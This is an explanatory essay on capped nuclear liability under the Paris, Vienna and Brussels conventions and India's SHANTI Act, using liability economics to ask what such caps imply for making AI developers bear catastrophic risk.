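# Capped nuclear liability and what it suggests for making AI developers bear catastrophic risk

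## How liability makes a risk-taker count other people's losses

Nuclear liability law consists of treaties and national statutes that determine who pays when a reactor accident harms people outside the plant. Most of these laws make the reactor's operator pay for the damage, even if it did nothing wrong. Most also cap the amount it must pay, leaving governments, other reactor owners or the victims to bear the rest. Lawmakers wrote the first of these rules between 1957 and 1963, when the industry was new, and some writers on artificial intelligence now want similar rules for companies that build the most capable AI systems. Judging the nuclear rules, or any copy of them, requires a little economics, mostly about why anyone would spend money to prevent a loss that falls on someone else.

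### Costs that land on other people

An external cost is a cost that one party's decision imposes on people who had no part in it. The International Monetary Fund explainer *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) uses the standard example of a polluting factory. Its owner counts the direct costs of production but ignores the neighbours' medical bills and the tourists who stay away. The owner's private cost is therefore lower than the social cost, which is the total cost to everyone, so the factory produces more than it would if its owner paid for everything. Internalization means making the party that creates a risk bear its cost to others, so that it weighs that cost when deciding.

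To make polluters count the harm they do to others, Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax them by an amount equal to that harm. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the people affected can sometimes bargain with the polluter instead. For example, a landlord might pay a nearby factory to pollute less and recover the money in higher rents. Helbling notes that such bargains need clear property rights, low negotiating costs and information that both sides share. They would probably not work for a nuclear reactor, because a large release might reach millions of people in several countries, and the operator knows far more about the plant than any of them.

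Another route is liability, which lets the operator decide how careful to be and has a court make it pay if something goes wrong. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, gives one practical reason to prefer this to a tax on risk. A court only has to measure harm that has already happened, whereas an official setting a tax has to estimate the harm in advance, including how likely it is. This matters for a reactor because its external cost is zero in most years and enormous in a rare year. Each year, a careful decision-maker should weigh the expected harm, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

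### Paying always, or paying only for carelessness

Strict liability requires an injurer to pay for the harm it causes, whether or not it was at fault. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Shavell describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability kept mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

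In the simplest theory, strict liability and negligence produce the same amount of care. A strictly liable operator faces the whole expected loss, so it keeps spending on safety until another euro would prevent less than a euro of expected harm. An operator under a negligence rule spends the same amount if the court sets the standard at that level, because meeting the standard removes its liability. Negligence is harder for a court to apply, because the court has to know what the right precautions were and whether the operator took them, while under strict liability it only has to add up the damage. For a reactor, a negligence rule would require the court to judge engineers' decisions about pump redundancy and operator training.

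The rules also differ in how much of the dangerous activity they allow, a distinction that goes back to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980). Under a negligence rule, a careful operator pays nothing for accidents that happen despite good care, so it ignores that risk and builds reactors that are not worth their full cost. Strict liability makes the operator pay for those accidents too.

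Compensation is what victims receive after an accident, while deterrence depends on what the operator expected to lose before it. If a government pays every victim in full from general taxes, the operator has no financial reason to be careful. If the operator instead pays the treasury a fine equal to the harm, it has a strong financial reason to be careful, but the victims get nothing. Shavell makes a case for deliberately separating compensation from deterrence. When an accident kills a child, the family's financial loss may be small and the true loss very large, so damages could cover the financial loss and an additional fine could supply the rest of the incentive. One can therefore infer little about incentives from the size of a compensation fund without knowing who pays into it and whether they pay more when they take more risk.

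### The operator's sum and society's sum

The standard model needs only a few symbols. Let x be what the operator spends on safety in a year, p(x) the probability of an accident that year, and D the harm to others if it happens. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra euro buys less than the one before. Society wants the smallest total of safety spending and expected harm:

x + p(x)·D

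The total is smallest at the point where spending one more euro on safety reduces expected harm by one euro. In symbols, −p′(x)·D = 1, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as spending rises.

The operator's own total is different:

x + p(x)·min(D, K, W)

K is the liability cap, the legal ceiling on what the operator must pay for one accident. W is the operator's wealth. The operator pays min(D, K, W), the smallest of the three amounts, because it never pays more than the harm, more than the law requires or more than it has. When D is the smallest, the two sums are the same and the operator does what society would want. When K or W is smaller than D, call the smallest amount L. The operator then stops spending where −p′(x)·L = 1. Since L is less than D, the last euro must reduce the probability by more to be worth spending. Reductions that large are available only at lower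 levels of spending, so the operator stops too early. Shavell likewise finds that legal ceilings on damages in general lead to too little care and too much of the activity.

Suppose a severe accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would cause €100 billion of harm, but liability is capped at €700 million. An upgrade costing €300,000 a year would halve the chance of an accident.

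| | Society | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Loss counted if the accident happens | €100 billion | €700 million |
| Expected loss per year | €1,000,000 | €7,000 |
| Yearly saving from halving the chance | €500,000 | €3,500 |
| Result after paying €300,000 for the upgrade | gain of €200,000 | loss of €296,500 |

The upgrade is worth buying, but an operator that considers only its liability will not buy it, because it would turn down any upgrade of this kind that cost more than €3,500 a year.

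These figures are severe but within the range experts have used. Faure and Fiore (2009), in *An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy*, drew on studies that estimated the worst-case damage at €10 billion to €100 billion and the probability of a core melt at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. On the estimates they used, about 19% of core melts would lead to a major release, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of a major release corresponds to a core melt about once in 19,000 reactor-years. The €700 million figure comes from the 2004 revision of one of the nuclear treaties.

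The model leaves out other influences on safety. An operator also stands to lose its own plant, which gives it a reason to take care whatever the cap. And a regulator can order the upgrade even if the operator would not choose to make it. Faure and Fiore accept that safety regulation may fill the gap, so the model shows only which way a cap pushes the operator, and evidence is needed to establish how much that matters in practice.

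### The internalized share

For Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), whose *Compensating Nuclear Damage* compares the American and international systems, the crucial question is whether the parties who create the nuclear risk face its social costs. The internalized share measures this as the percentage of the expected harm to others that the risk-taker expects to pay for. In the example, the operator expects to pay €7,000 out of €1,000,000, so the internalized share is 0.7%. The upgrade would not change this share, because halving the probability halves both figures.

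Real accidents vary in size, and a real reactor's internalized share depends mostly on the cost of the largest ones, which nobody knows well. Faure and Fiore report that the other 81% of core melts would cause minor or medium accidents costing less than €500 million each, which is under the cap. Suppose every one of those cost the full €500 million and every major accident cost €100 billion. The average harm per core melt would be about €19.4 billion and the operator's average payment about €540 million. The operator would pay in full for four accidents out of five but still bear just under 3% of the expected harm. If major accidents cost €10 billion, its share would rise to about 23%.

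In this example, a low share distorts the choice of precautions more than the price of electricity. The operator fails to count €993,000 of expected harm a year. Faure and Fiore put a typical French reactor's output at about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year and its production cost at 3 euro cents each, so the missing cost is roughly half a percent of the total. Adding it would hardly change anyone's decision to build a reactor, but it would reverse the decision about the upgrade.

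### When the operator cannot pay

A party is judgment-proof when it owes more than it owns, so its victims cannot collect the full debt. The best-known formal treatment of this problem is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Similarly, Shavell wrote, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and might then spend too little on its safety because it can lose at most $100 million. In his model, a strictly liable injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care then rises with wealth.

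When an injurer can't pay for all the harm, a negligence rule gives it more reason to take precautions than strict liability does, which Shavell credits to a 1983 article by J. S. Summers. Under strict liability a precaution only makes paying less likely, while under negligence it can remove the duty to pay entirely. But this advantage is too small when the harm far exceeds the injurer's wealth. In the earlier example, if courts would find any operator without the €300,000 upgrade negligent, buying it would save the operator the full €7,000 a year instead of €3,500, still far less than the upgrade's price.

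If an accident bankrupts an operator, the money it spent on safety would have gone to its victims anyway, so precautions are slightly cheaper for it than they look. In principle, this could even lead to too much care. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines how the comparison of the two rules depends on whether care requires money or only effort. At a yearly accident probability of 1 in 100,000, the discount is a thousandth of a percent, which is small enough to ignore for reactors.

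The cap weakens the incentive to make an accident smaller even more than the incentive to make it less likely. Suppose a better filter would cut the harm from €100 billion to €50 billion without changing the probability. Society would again save €500,000 a year in expected harm, but the operator would save nothing because it pays €700 million either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same reasoning to an AI system that kills a million people: once the damages would bankrupt the developer, it has no further financial reason to care whether the harm is larger.

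A judgment-proof party has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that he would never have paid. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and Shavell found that the effect on care then depends on whether the insurer can observe precautions and price them. If it can, the operator pays a premium equal to the true expected harm and chooses the right level of care. Otherwise, the operator takes less care than it would uninsured, because its own money is no longer at risk. For example, a utility worth $200 million with a compulsory $1 billion policy might skip extra inspections that it would have paid for without insurance.

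### A cap set by law and a cap set by bankruptcy

K and W have the same effect in the formula. An operator with a €700 million legal cap and an operator with €700 million to its name make the same decision about the upgrade. A legislature can raise K with a vote, but once K is above W, raising it further does nothing by itself. Faure and Vanden Borre note that Germany, Switzerland and Japan have made their operators' liability unlimited. The limit there is the operator's wealth and insurance. A legal cap that binds also lets a rich operator keep the rest of its fortune while victims go unpaid, whereas a bankrupt operator has no fortune left for them to claim.

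Raising W takes other tools. One is to admit only firms with enough assets, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can exclude firms that ought to take part. A firm may be able to pay for the harm it causes on average without owning enough to pay for its worst accident. Another tool is to make parent companies liable along with the firm. A Pigouvian charge also avoids the problem, since many operators could pay €1 million a year, though none could pay €100 billion at once. However, someone would have to justify the accident probability of 1 in 100,000 used to set the charge.

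A legal cap on liability does not always reduce what a company stands to lose. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a proposal for AI developers, that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so a legal cap well above what a firm could pay, combined with compulsory insurance up to that cap, is better than no cap. If a company worth €1 billion must insure for €10 billion, the money available to victims rises about tenfold. Whether the company also becomes more careful depends on the insurer, for the reason Shavell gave in 1986, and this seems to be the weakest part of the argument.

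The main nuclear liability laws are the Paris Convention of 1960, the Vienna Convention of 1963 and, in the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. They cover an industry whose worst accident could cost more than any firm or insurer could pay. AI policy writers cite them for this reason, and many think AI developers are in the same position. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges Congress to prepare federal coverage for catastrophic AI losses, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act.

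## Why nuclear law makes only the operator liable, without proof of fault

Between 1957 and 1963, governments wanted companies to build reactors, but the companies feared that a single accident could ruin them. Under ordinary tort law, victims could have sued the utility that ran the plant, the firm that designed it and the maker of any part that failed. Insurers had almost no accident record to base prices on and would not offer unlimited cover. People living near the plants worried that after an accident they might spend years proving whose mistake had released the radiation, only to find that the firm at fault could not pay.

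Under the resulting laws, victims got a defendant they could identify at once, who owed them compensation without proof of fault and had to keep money ready to pay it. In exchange, states could limit the operator's liability in amount and time, and under the treaties victims gave up the right to sue suppliers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sponsored the Vienna Convention, argues in *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* that without limits a worst-case accident could create larger debts than any company had faced before, and that operators would struggle to insure against them. It describes the outcome as a compromise between victims' and operators' interests. Suppliers seem to have done best, since they got full protection and gave up very little.

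### Strict liability and its exceptions

Strict liability mostly helps victims, who would otherwise have to prove that the operator was at fault. The evidence about a reactor accident is inside the plant, which may be too contaminated to enter, and the people who understand that evidence work for the operator. The IAEA's reasons for the rule include the difficulty of proving negligence and the special danger of nuclear activity.

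The treaties call this liability "absolute", but it has exceptions. An operator owes nothing for an accident directly due to armed conflict, civil war or insurrection. The original Paris and Vienna texts also excused the operator after "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", unless the law of the country where the reactor stands provided otherwise. Later revisions of both treaties removed this exception.

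A utility can do little about an invasion, so the war exception is fairly easy to defend. The natural disaster exception is much harder to defend, because the operator chooses the site and the height of the sea wall. If an exceptional flood cancels the operator's liability, a higher wall does not reduce the compensation it owes. The exception therefore removes the incentive to take the precautions that matter in an extreme flood or earthquake.

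### One defendant

Exclusive liability, which lawyers also call channelling, means that victims can sue only the operator, not suppliers or anyone else. In the United States, victims can sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays the claim, so the result is similar.

The IAEA gives two reasons for exclusive liability. It avoids long lawsuits in which the operator and its suppliers blame one another, and it lets insurers concentrate their money on one policy. Suppose insurers will risk at most €700 million on a single reactor. If the operator and nine suppliers each needed cover against the same accident, each could buy about €70 million of cover. Victims who proved that only the pump maker was at fault would collect about €70 million from its insurer. If only the operator is liable, the full €700 million is available whoever made the mistake.

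The operator pays for its suppliers' mistakes as well as its own, so it has a reason to check their work, at least up to its liability cap. The suppliers are not liable to victims. They can be made to pay only through recourse, the operator's right to recover from someone else what it has paid to victims. The Vienna Convention allows recourse only when a written contract expressly provides for it, or against an individual who meant to cause the damage.

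### A fixed sum, a deadline and one court

Strict liability does little for victims if the operator cannot pay. The treaties therefore require operators to have financial security, meaning insurance or other funds available to pay claims. This helps victims most when the accident has also bankrupted the operator. As with any compulsory insurance, its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe the operator's precautions and set premiums accordingly.

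The original treaties generally gave victims ten years from the accident to claim. The revisions extended this to thirty years for death and personal injury and kept ten for other damage. Operators and insurers wanted a deadline because, as the IAEA explains, they would otherwise have to hold reserves for decades against claims of unknown size. Showing that radiation caused a particular illness also becomes harder over time. But many radiation-induced cancers take more than ten years to appear, so the original rule barred claims from some of the most seriously injured people. The ten-year limit also reduced the operator's internalized share. If a fifth of the harm appeared after the deadline, that share could not exceed 80%, even without a cap.

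The treaties also send all claims to the courts of one country, usually the one where the accident happened, partly because liability is capped. If courts in several countries made awards from the same limited fund, the first to finish might use it up, and the IAEA warns that fair distribution might then be impossible. Using one country's courts helps victims as a group, although foreign victims have to claim in an unfamiliar legal system. It also protects the operator from foreign courts that might award far more than domestic courts would.

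In return, foreign victims get equal treatment. The court may not discriminate by nationality, domicile or residence, so an operator cannot reduce its liability by building near a border so that more of the harm falls abroad. But the original Vienna Convention guaranteed nothing to people in countries outside the treaty. Its 1997 revision gave them access to compensation, with some exceptions. When the damage far exceeds the cap, equal treatment affects only how victims share the money, because the operator pays the same total either way.

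### India's rule for defective parts

If a reactor fails because a valve maker skipped a test, the treaties have victims claim from the operator, which pays up to its cap. The valve maker owes nothing unless it agreed in writing to reimburse the operator. This looks unfair, and it also seems to give the valve maker no financial reason to prevent the accident, though it could have done so most easily.

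India's legislators wrote the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 with Bhopal in mind, where a 1984 gas leak from a chemical plant controlled by an American company killed thousands of people. The Act made the operator strictly liable but gave it wider recourse than the treaties did. The operator could recover from a supplier if a contract provided for it, if the harm was deliberate or, under section 17(b), if defective equipment or sub-standard services had caused the accident.

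Most foreign reactor companies stayed away from India. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright calls supplier liability a key factor in their reluctance. Outlook India's *The SHANTI Bill, 2025*, which attacks the new law, also says that foreign vendors would not sell reactors unless India neutralised section 17(b), and that projects stalled for over a decade despite the 2005 nuclear deal with the United States. Section 17(b) was probably not the only cause. Russia's state-owned Rosatom continued to build reactors at Kudankulam, and Westinghouse, the leading American candidate, went bankrupt in 2017 because of its projects at home.

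The recourse clause also exposed suppliers to less liability than its reputation suggests. An operator could recover only compensation it had paid, which the Act capped at 1,500 crore (15 billion) rupees per accident, although Norton Rose Fulbright writes of "open ended liability". The cap is about $170 million at the exchange rate in Mondaq's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill 2025*, while a large reactor costs billions. Suppliers may have worried more about section 46 of the Act, which preserved claims under other laws and might have let victims sue them without any cap.

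### What the SHANTI Act changes

In December 2025 India's Parliament passed the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. It allows private Indian companies to build and own nuclear plants, as part of a plan to increase capacity from about 8.8 gigawatts to 100 by 2047. It also removes operators' right of recourse against suppliers for defective parts. An operator can now recover only from a supplier whose written contract allows it, or from someone who intended to cause the damage. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025) welcomes this as an end to ambiguity and notes that it matches the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a 1997 treaty that India has joined. According to South First's *Modi’s SHANTI Bill promises peace for nuclear suppliers*, the new law also bars the tort claims against operators that section 46 had allowed.

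The 2010 Act set one cap for every reactor of 10 megawatts or more. The new Act varies the cap with a reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces, which is roughly three times its electrical output.

| Thermal power of the reactor | Cap, crore rupees | Approximate US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3,600 MW | 3,000 | 340 million |
| Above 1,500 and up to 3,600 MW | 1,500 | 170 million |
| Above 750 and up to 1,500 MW | 750 | 85 million |
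| Above 150 and up to 750 MW | 300 | 34 million |
| Up to 150 MW | 100 | 11 million |

This doubles the cap for the largest reactors and at least halves it for those of 1,500 megawatts or less. Westinghouse's AP1000 produces about 3,400 megawatts of heat, so its cap stays at 1,500 crore, while the cap for the larger French EPR rises to 3,000 crore. Smaller reactors contain less radioactive material, which is a reasonable argument for grading the cap by size. Public money covers losses above the operator's cap. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas puts the combined limit for operator and government at 300 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or about $411 million at the 2020 exchange rate that the IAEA gives.

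Published accounts disagree about whether any of India's SHANTI Act is in force. Oak and Budhwar (2026) write in *SHANTI Act and India’s Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* that the Act came into force with the president's assent on 20 December 2025, while Norton Rose Fulbright gives the following day. According to Chambers' *Nuclear Energy Act Transforming India’s Nuclear Energy Landscape*, the official gazette published the Act on 21 December, but the Act takes effect only when the government appoints a date, and different provisions can have different dates.

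The Act's liability provisions were probably not in force during the consultation on its draft rules in August and September 2026, so the 2010 law, including section 17(b), would still have governed an accident. *India's Nuclear Rulebook Begins to Take Shape* (2026), by the Indian law firm Fox Mandal, said during the consultation that the government had yet to bring the Act's provisions into force. In July, the government had told Parliament that it would consider private applications only after it had issued the rules, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). The consultation was open until 4 September, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Public Consultation on Draft SHANTI Rules and Draft SHANTI Regulations* (2026).

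The no-fault principle seems to have survived. Toppo's (2025) summary for the research institute PRS, *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, lists it among the provisions the Bill retained, along with compulsory insurance and the exception for natural disasters. Norton Rose Fulbright agrees that strict liability continues. The draft rules also state that the operator's liability is strict and no-fault, according to Open Magazine's *Who Pays If a Nuclear Accident Happens?* (2026).

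Those rules would let operators meet the financial security requirement with insurance, pledged assets or both. Indian Infrastructure's *DAE issues Draft SHANTI Rules, 2026* (2026) reports a margin of 1 to 1.33 for pledged shares and bonds, so an operator would apparently need to pledge about 4,000 crore rupees' worth to cover a liability of 3,000 crore rupees. Plants owned by the central government are exempt from the requirement.

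### The dispute over suppliers

In Parliament, the government insisted that India needed the Bill to expand nuclear power and refused to send it to a committee. According to ThePrint's *The enhanced powers of govt under SHANTI Bill*, opposition member Shashi Tharoor objected that the cap was too low and the government had not learned from Chernobyl.

A group led by the former civil servant E.A.S. Sarma took the dispute to the Supreme Court in February 2026. They want operators and suppliers to be jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect full compensation from either. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to provisions of the SHANTI Act, 2025* (2026) sets out their case, which relies on the polluter-pays principle and India's doctrine of absolute liability. The Court established that doctrine in 1987, after a gas leak in Delhi, and it makes hazardous industries liable without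 limit. According to The Pioneer's *SC terms SHANTI Act a sensitive legislative issue*, the group's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, also argued that the Act encourages foreign suppliers to cut corners on safety.

The judges have been reluctant to strike down the cap. At a hearing in May they called it a "very sensitive legislative policy issue", according to Tribune's *SC calls Rs 3,000 crore cap on nuclear liability* (2026). In their August order in *EAS Sarma versus Union of India* (2026), they asked the government only whether anything in law would stop a constitutional court from setting fair compensation after an accident, whatever the Act provides, and listed the case again for 14 October. If courts have that power, they could award more than the cap, though the order leaves open whether the operator or the state would pay the extra.

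### Whether anything replaces the supplier's liability

LiveLaw's *Shared Liability* calls section 17(b) a critical incentive for safety, because suppliers knew they would be financially accountable for defects. This is doubtful because the expected payments were small. An operator could recover at most about $170 million. If a core melt happens once in 19,000 reactor-years, as in the earlier example, a supplier responsible for every melt would expect to pay about $9,000 a year per reactor. That gives a supplier little reason to improve quality control at its factory or to stay out of a large market, so suppliers were presumably more afraid of uncapped suits, the precedent or a single bad year than of the average cost.

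The figure is so small because of the cap. Uncapped joint and several liability, which the petitioners seem to want, would create a much stronger incentive, because a large supplier may own far more than the operator. It would also bring back the duplicated insurance and long lawsuits that exclusive liability avoids. Companies that refused to sell under section 17(b) would be unlikely to accept it.

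Defenders of exclusive liability reply that contracts can make suppliers liable instead. Brookings' *Liability Legislation for Indian Nuclear Energy Business Is Enacted*, on India's 2010 law, points out that an operator could hold a supplier liable by contract even without section 17(b), and that energy-sector contracts generally make suppliers liable to some extent. In South Korea, operators have recourse against suppliers unless the contract excludes it.

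However, an operator will pay for better parts only to avoid losses it expects to bear itself. The operator of the earlier reactor counted only €7,000 of the €1 million in expected harm each year. Suppose a faulty valve accounts for a fifth of that reactor's risk, both of core melts and of major releases, and proper testing would remove that risk for €50,000 a year.

The testing would save other people €200,000 a year in expected harm, but it would save the operator only €1,400 in expected liability for such releases. A core melt also destroys the plant, however. If the plant is worth €5 billion and is uninsured, avoiding a fifth of the core melts is worth about €52,600 a year to its owner, which is just enough to make the testing worth paying for. The operator would not pay to test a part that only keeps radiation inside the building after the core has melted, because the plant is already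 lost by then and the testing would save the operator only the €1,400. Contracts can therefore give suppliers a decent reason to prevent meltdowns, but hardly any reason to limit the harm a meltdown does to the neighbours.

Operators also have limited bargaining power. Only a few companies sell large reactors, and those that refused to accept recourse under a statute are unlikely to agree to it in a contract. South Korea's default may help a little, since the supplier has to ask to exclude recourse and perhaps give something in return.

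That leaves much of the safety work to regulators, who can order testing whether or not the parties would gain from it. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026) reports that India's draft rules would license a foreign design only if the regulator in its home country has approved it and a reactor of that design is already operating somewhere. This would keep out unproven designs, but inspectors would still have to catch defects such as bad welds in reactors built to proven designs.

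The petitioners also doubt the independence of India's regulator, the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board. The government appoints the Board's members on the advice of a committee chosen by the Atomic Energy Commission, and Toppo notes that the Commission's chairperson also heads the council that hears appeals against the Board's decisions. The SHANTI Act does at least give the Board a statutory basis.

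International rules on reactor safety came long after the rules protecting suppliers from liability. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) describes how few binding international commitments on reactor safety existed before 1986. States adopted a convention with safety benchmarks in 1994, 34 years after the Paris Convention. Until then, a country buying a foreign reactor depended mostly on its own inspectors and those of the seller's country.

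Reputation probably matters a lot to a company that sells whole reactors, since it could lose years of orders after a meltdown. It matters less to a little-known maker of cables or valves. In 2012 and 2013, South Korean investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, even though operators there had recourse by default. Buyers also need to find out which part failed before they can avoid its maker. The SHANTI Act lets the Indian government prohibit the publication of nuclear information, and the petitioners are challenging that power too.

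## What operators, states and victims each bear under the Paris and Vienna conventions

The first nuclear liability treaties required little money from operators. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, an operator owed at most 15 million SDR per accident (a unit the treaty adopted later), or about $21 million at the 2020 exchange rate. Its country could set a different limit, as low as 5 million SDR. The Vienna Convention of 1963 let a country cap liability at $5 million or any higher amount, and liability was unlimited if the country set no cap.

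The Vienna minimum of $5 million is worth much more in today's dollars, because the treaty defines its dollar as a fixed weight of gold. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026), a table of national rules, quotes the definition, which uses the 1963 price of $35 an ounce. At that price, $5 million bought about 143,000 ounces, which would cost around $570 million at a gold price of $4,000 an ounce. The table lists $5 million for the Philippines, with no adjustment for gold, while Brazil applies the gold amount and requires $235 million of insurance.

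### Three layers of money

In 2004 governments agreed much larger sums for the Paris Convention and the Brussels Supplementary Convention, a companion treaty under which a group of mostly western European countries add public money. The Paris revision took effect only on 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Protocol to Amend the Paris Convention on Nuclear Third Party Liability*. By then inflation had reduced the value of the new sums. At 2% a year, €700 million in 2022 would buy what €490 million had bought in 2004.

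The revision replaced the old maximum with a minimum. A country must now make the operator of an ordinary power reactor liable for at least €700 million. It can then cap liability at that amount, cap it at a higher one or set no cap. Victims in France face a cap of €700 million because France chose the lowest figure the treaty allows.

The Brussels revision, the *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party* (2004), sets three layers of compensation. The operator's insurance or other financial security normally pays the first €700 million or more. The installation state, the country where the reactor stands, then pays until the total reaches €1.2 billion. All the Brussels countries jointly pay the next €300 million. The three layers together total €1.5 billion, though some reports mistakenly describe that sum as public money on top of the operator's share.

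The countries divide the joint layer by a formula that gives 35% of the weight to national income and 65% to the thermal power of each country's reactors. France has roughly a sixth of the group's income and two-thirds of its reactor capacity, so it would owe almost half, or about €148 million, wherever the accident happened. Denmark, which has no reactors, would pay only on its income. The formula does not include safety, so a government pays at the same rate however well it regulates its reactors.

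### A €100 billion accident

Suppose the €100 billion accident in the earlier example happened in France.

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, through its financial security | €700 million | 0.7% |
| The French state | €500 million | 0.5% |
| All Brussels countries jointly | €300 million | 0.3% |
| Nobody (residual loss) | €98.5 billion | 98.5% |

A family that lost a €200,000 house would receive €3,000 if a court divided the money in proportion to losses. The family could receive even less, because the Brussels revision lets a country set "equitable criteria" for sharing the money when damage exceeds €1.5 billion, and the country could choose to pay for injuries first. Taxpayers outside France would contribute only about €150 million, because France owes all of the second layer and nearly half of the joint layer.

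The layers work much better in a moderate accident, which seems to be what the drafters had in mind. If the damage came to €500 million, the operator would pay for all of it. At €1.5 billion, every victim with a valid claim could still receive full compensation, but the operator would pay 47% of it, and its share would keep shrinking as the damage grew.

The residual loss in the table is only what the treaties leave unpaid. After a disaster, the French government would face enormous pressure to pay more and probably would, but the treaties don't require it to, and the other governments would owe nothing further. France also owns all of EDF, the operator, so French taxpayers back the first layer as well as the second.

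### The Vienna minimum and the worldwide fund

A 1997 protocol raised the Vienna convention's minimum liability to 300 million SDR, about $411 million at the 2020 rate. A country can reduce the operator's liability to 150 million SDR if public money makes up the difference. Romanian law allows this, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The United Arab Emirates set liability above the minimum, at 450 million SDR.

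The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (CSC), also from 1997, adds an international fund. A country can join it from either the Paris or the Vienna system, or from neither if its law meets the treaty's conditions. The installation state must ensure that 300 million SDR is available. Beyond that, each member contributes 300 SDR per megawatt of its reactors' thermal power, so a large reactor adds about 1 million SDR to the fund. Members add a further tenth of the total from these contributions, divided in proportion to their United Nations dues. A ceiling limits what any one country must send abroad.

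The Nuclear Energy Agency's table puts the fund at only 117.9 million SDR, or roughly $160 million. Before Britain joined in January 2026, the minister Vallance (2025) wrote to Parliament, putting Britain's contribution at £6.6 million and noting that no country had ever called on the fund. If a member with only the minimum cover had a €100 billion accident, the two layers together would supply around €500 million, or half a percent of the damage.

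Half of the CSC fund is normally available only for damage outside the installation state. A country can avoid this restriction by guaranteeing 600 million SDR itself, which gives governments a reason to raise their national amounts to that level.

The CSC also allows the installation state to recover the public money from an operator that was at fault, which could make operators more careful. In a country that used this option, careless operators would owe more than careful ones. The amount would still be tiny compared with the damage from the worst accidents, and operators could pay it only if they had money left.

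### What countries have chosen

The Nuclear Energy Agency updated its table in February 2026, but many of the rows are older.

| Country | Operator's liability | Financial security | The country's own public money | Row last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €700 million | €700 million | Up to a total of €1.2 billion | January 2022 |
| Netherlands | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | Up to a total of €3.2 billion | January 2022 |
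| Germany | Unlimited | €2.5 billion | Up to €2.5 billion | February 2024 |
| Canada | C$1 billion | C$1 billion | Only if Parliament votes for it | January 2026 |
| China | 300 million yuan | 300 million yuan | 800 million yuan, or more if the State Council approves | June 2011 |

Liability is the amount an operator legally owes, and financial security is the part it must have ready beforehand. The two amounts are the same in France but very different in Germany. Suppose an operator has €10 billion, including its insurance, and causes €100 billion of damage. It would lose all €10 billion under German law, but under French law it would pay €700 million and keep €9.3 billion, even though its victims still had uncompensated losses. In the German case, the Brussels countries, including Germany, would still owe their joint €300 million, even while the operator had money left.

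Elsewhere the gap between what operators owe and the financial security they must hold is wider. The table's 2014 entry for Russia shows unlimited liability and no required amount of security. Japan's operators also have unlimited liability, with 120 billion yen secured. Some countries that cap liability leave a gap too. In the 2017 Czech entry, operators are liable for up to 8 billion koruna but must secure only 2 billion, so victims might have to collect most of the money from a company in serious trouble.

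Germany's law is the strictest of the five, but the country shut its last power reactors in April 2023. The Dutch system is the most generous of those with caps, mainly because of the state's contribution. It would cover a €3 billion accident in full, while the French system would cover half. In a €100 billion accident, Dutch victims would still be about €97 billion short.

China belongs to none of these treaties, and its operators are liable for a little under €40 million, about a twentieth of the French figure. China's entry is fifteen years old and predates most of its reactors, so the amounts may have changed. India's entry, dated January 2026, still gives 1,500 crore rupees for every large reactor, which is the figure in the 2010 Act that the new law will replace.

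### Why the caps are where they are

The caps would be many times higher if lawmakers had based them on expected damage. No fixed cap in a Paris or Vienna country comes close to even €10 billion, the lower of Faure and Fiore's worst-case figures. The preamble to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (1989) gives two aims, to compensate victims adequately and to avoid hindering the nuclear industry. Article 7 let a country raise or lower the 15 million SDR cap according to the insurance its operators could obtain. The likely damage mattered only as a reason to set a lower cap for installations that posed less risk.

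Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Nuclear Liability and Compensation Act* (2026) lists the considerations behind Canada's C$1 billion cap: the cost of a controlled release of radiation, the cover that insurers could offer at a reasonable price, and international standards. A controlled release is much milder than a core melt that escapes the containment building. The government now proposes a cap of C$1.2 billion from January 2027, a figure it reached by adding five years of inflation. Natural Resources Canada expects the process to finish by the end of 2026, according to its *Statutory Five-Year Review of the Maximum Limit for Operators (2026)*.

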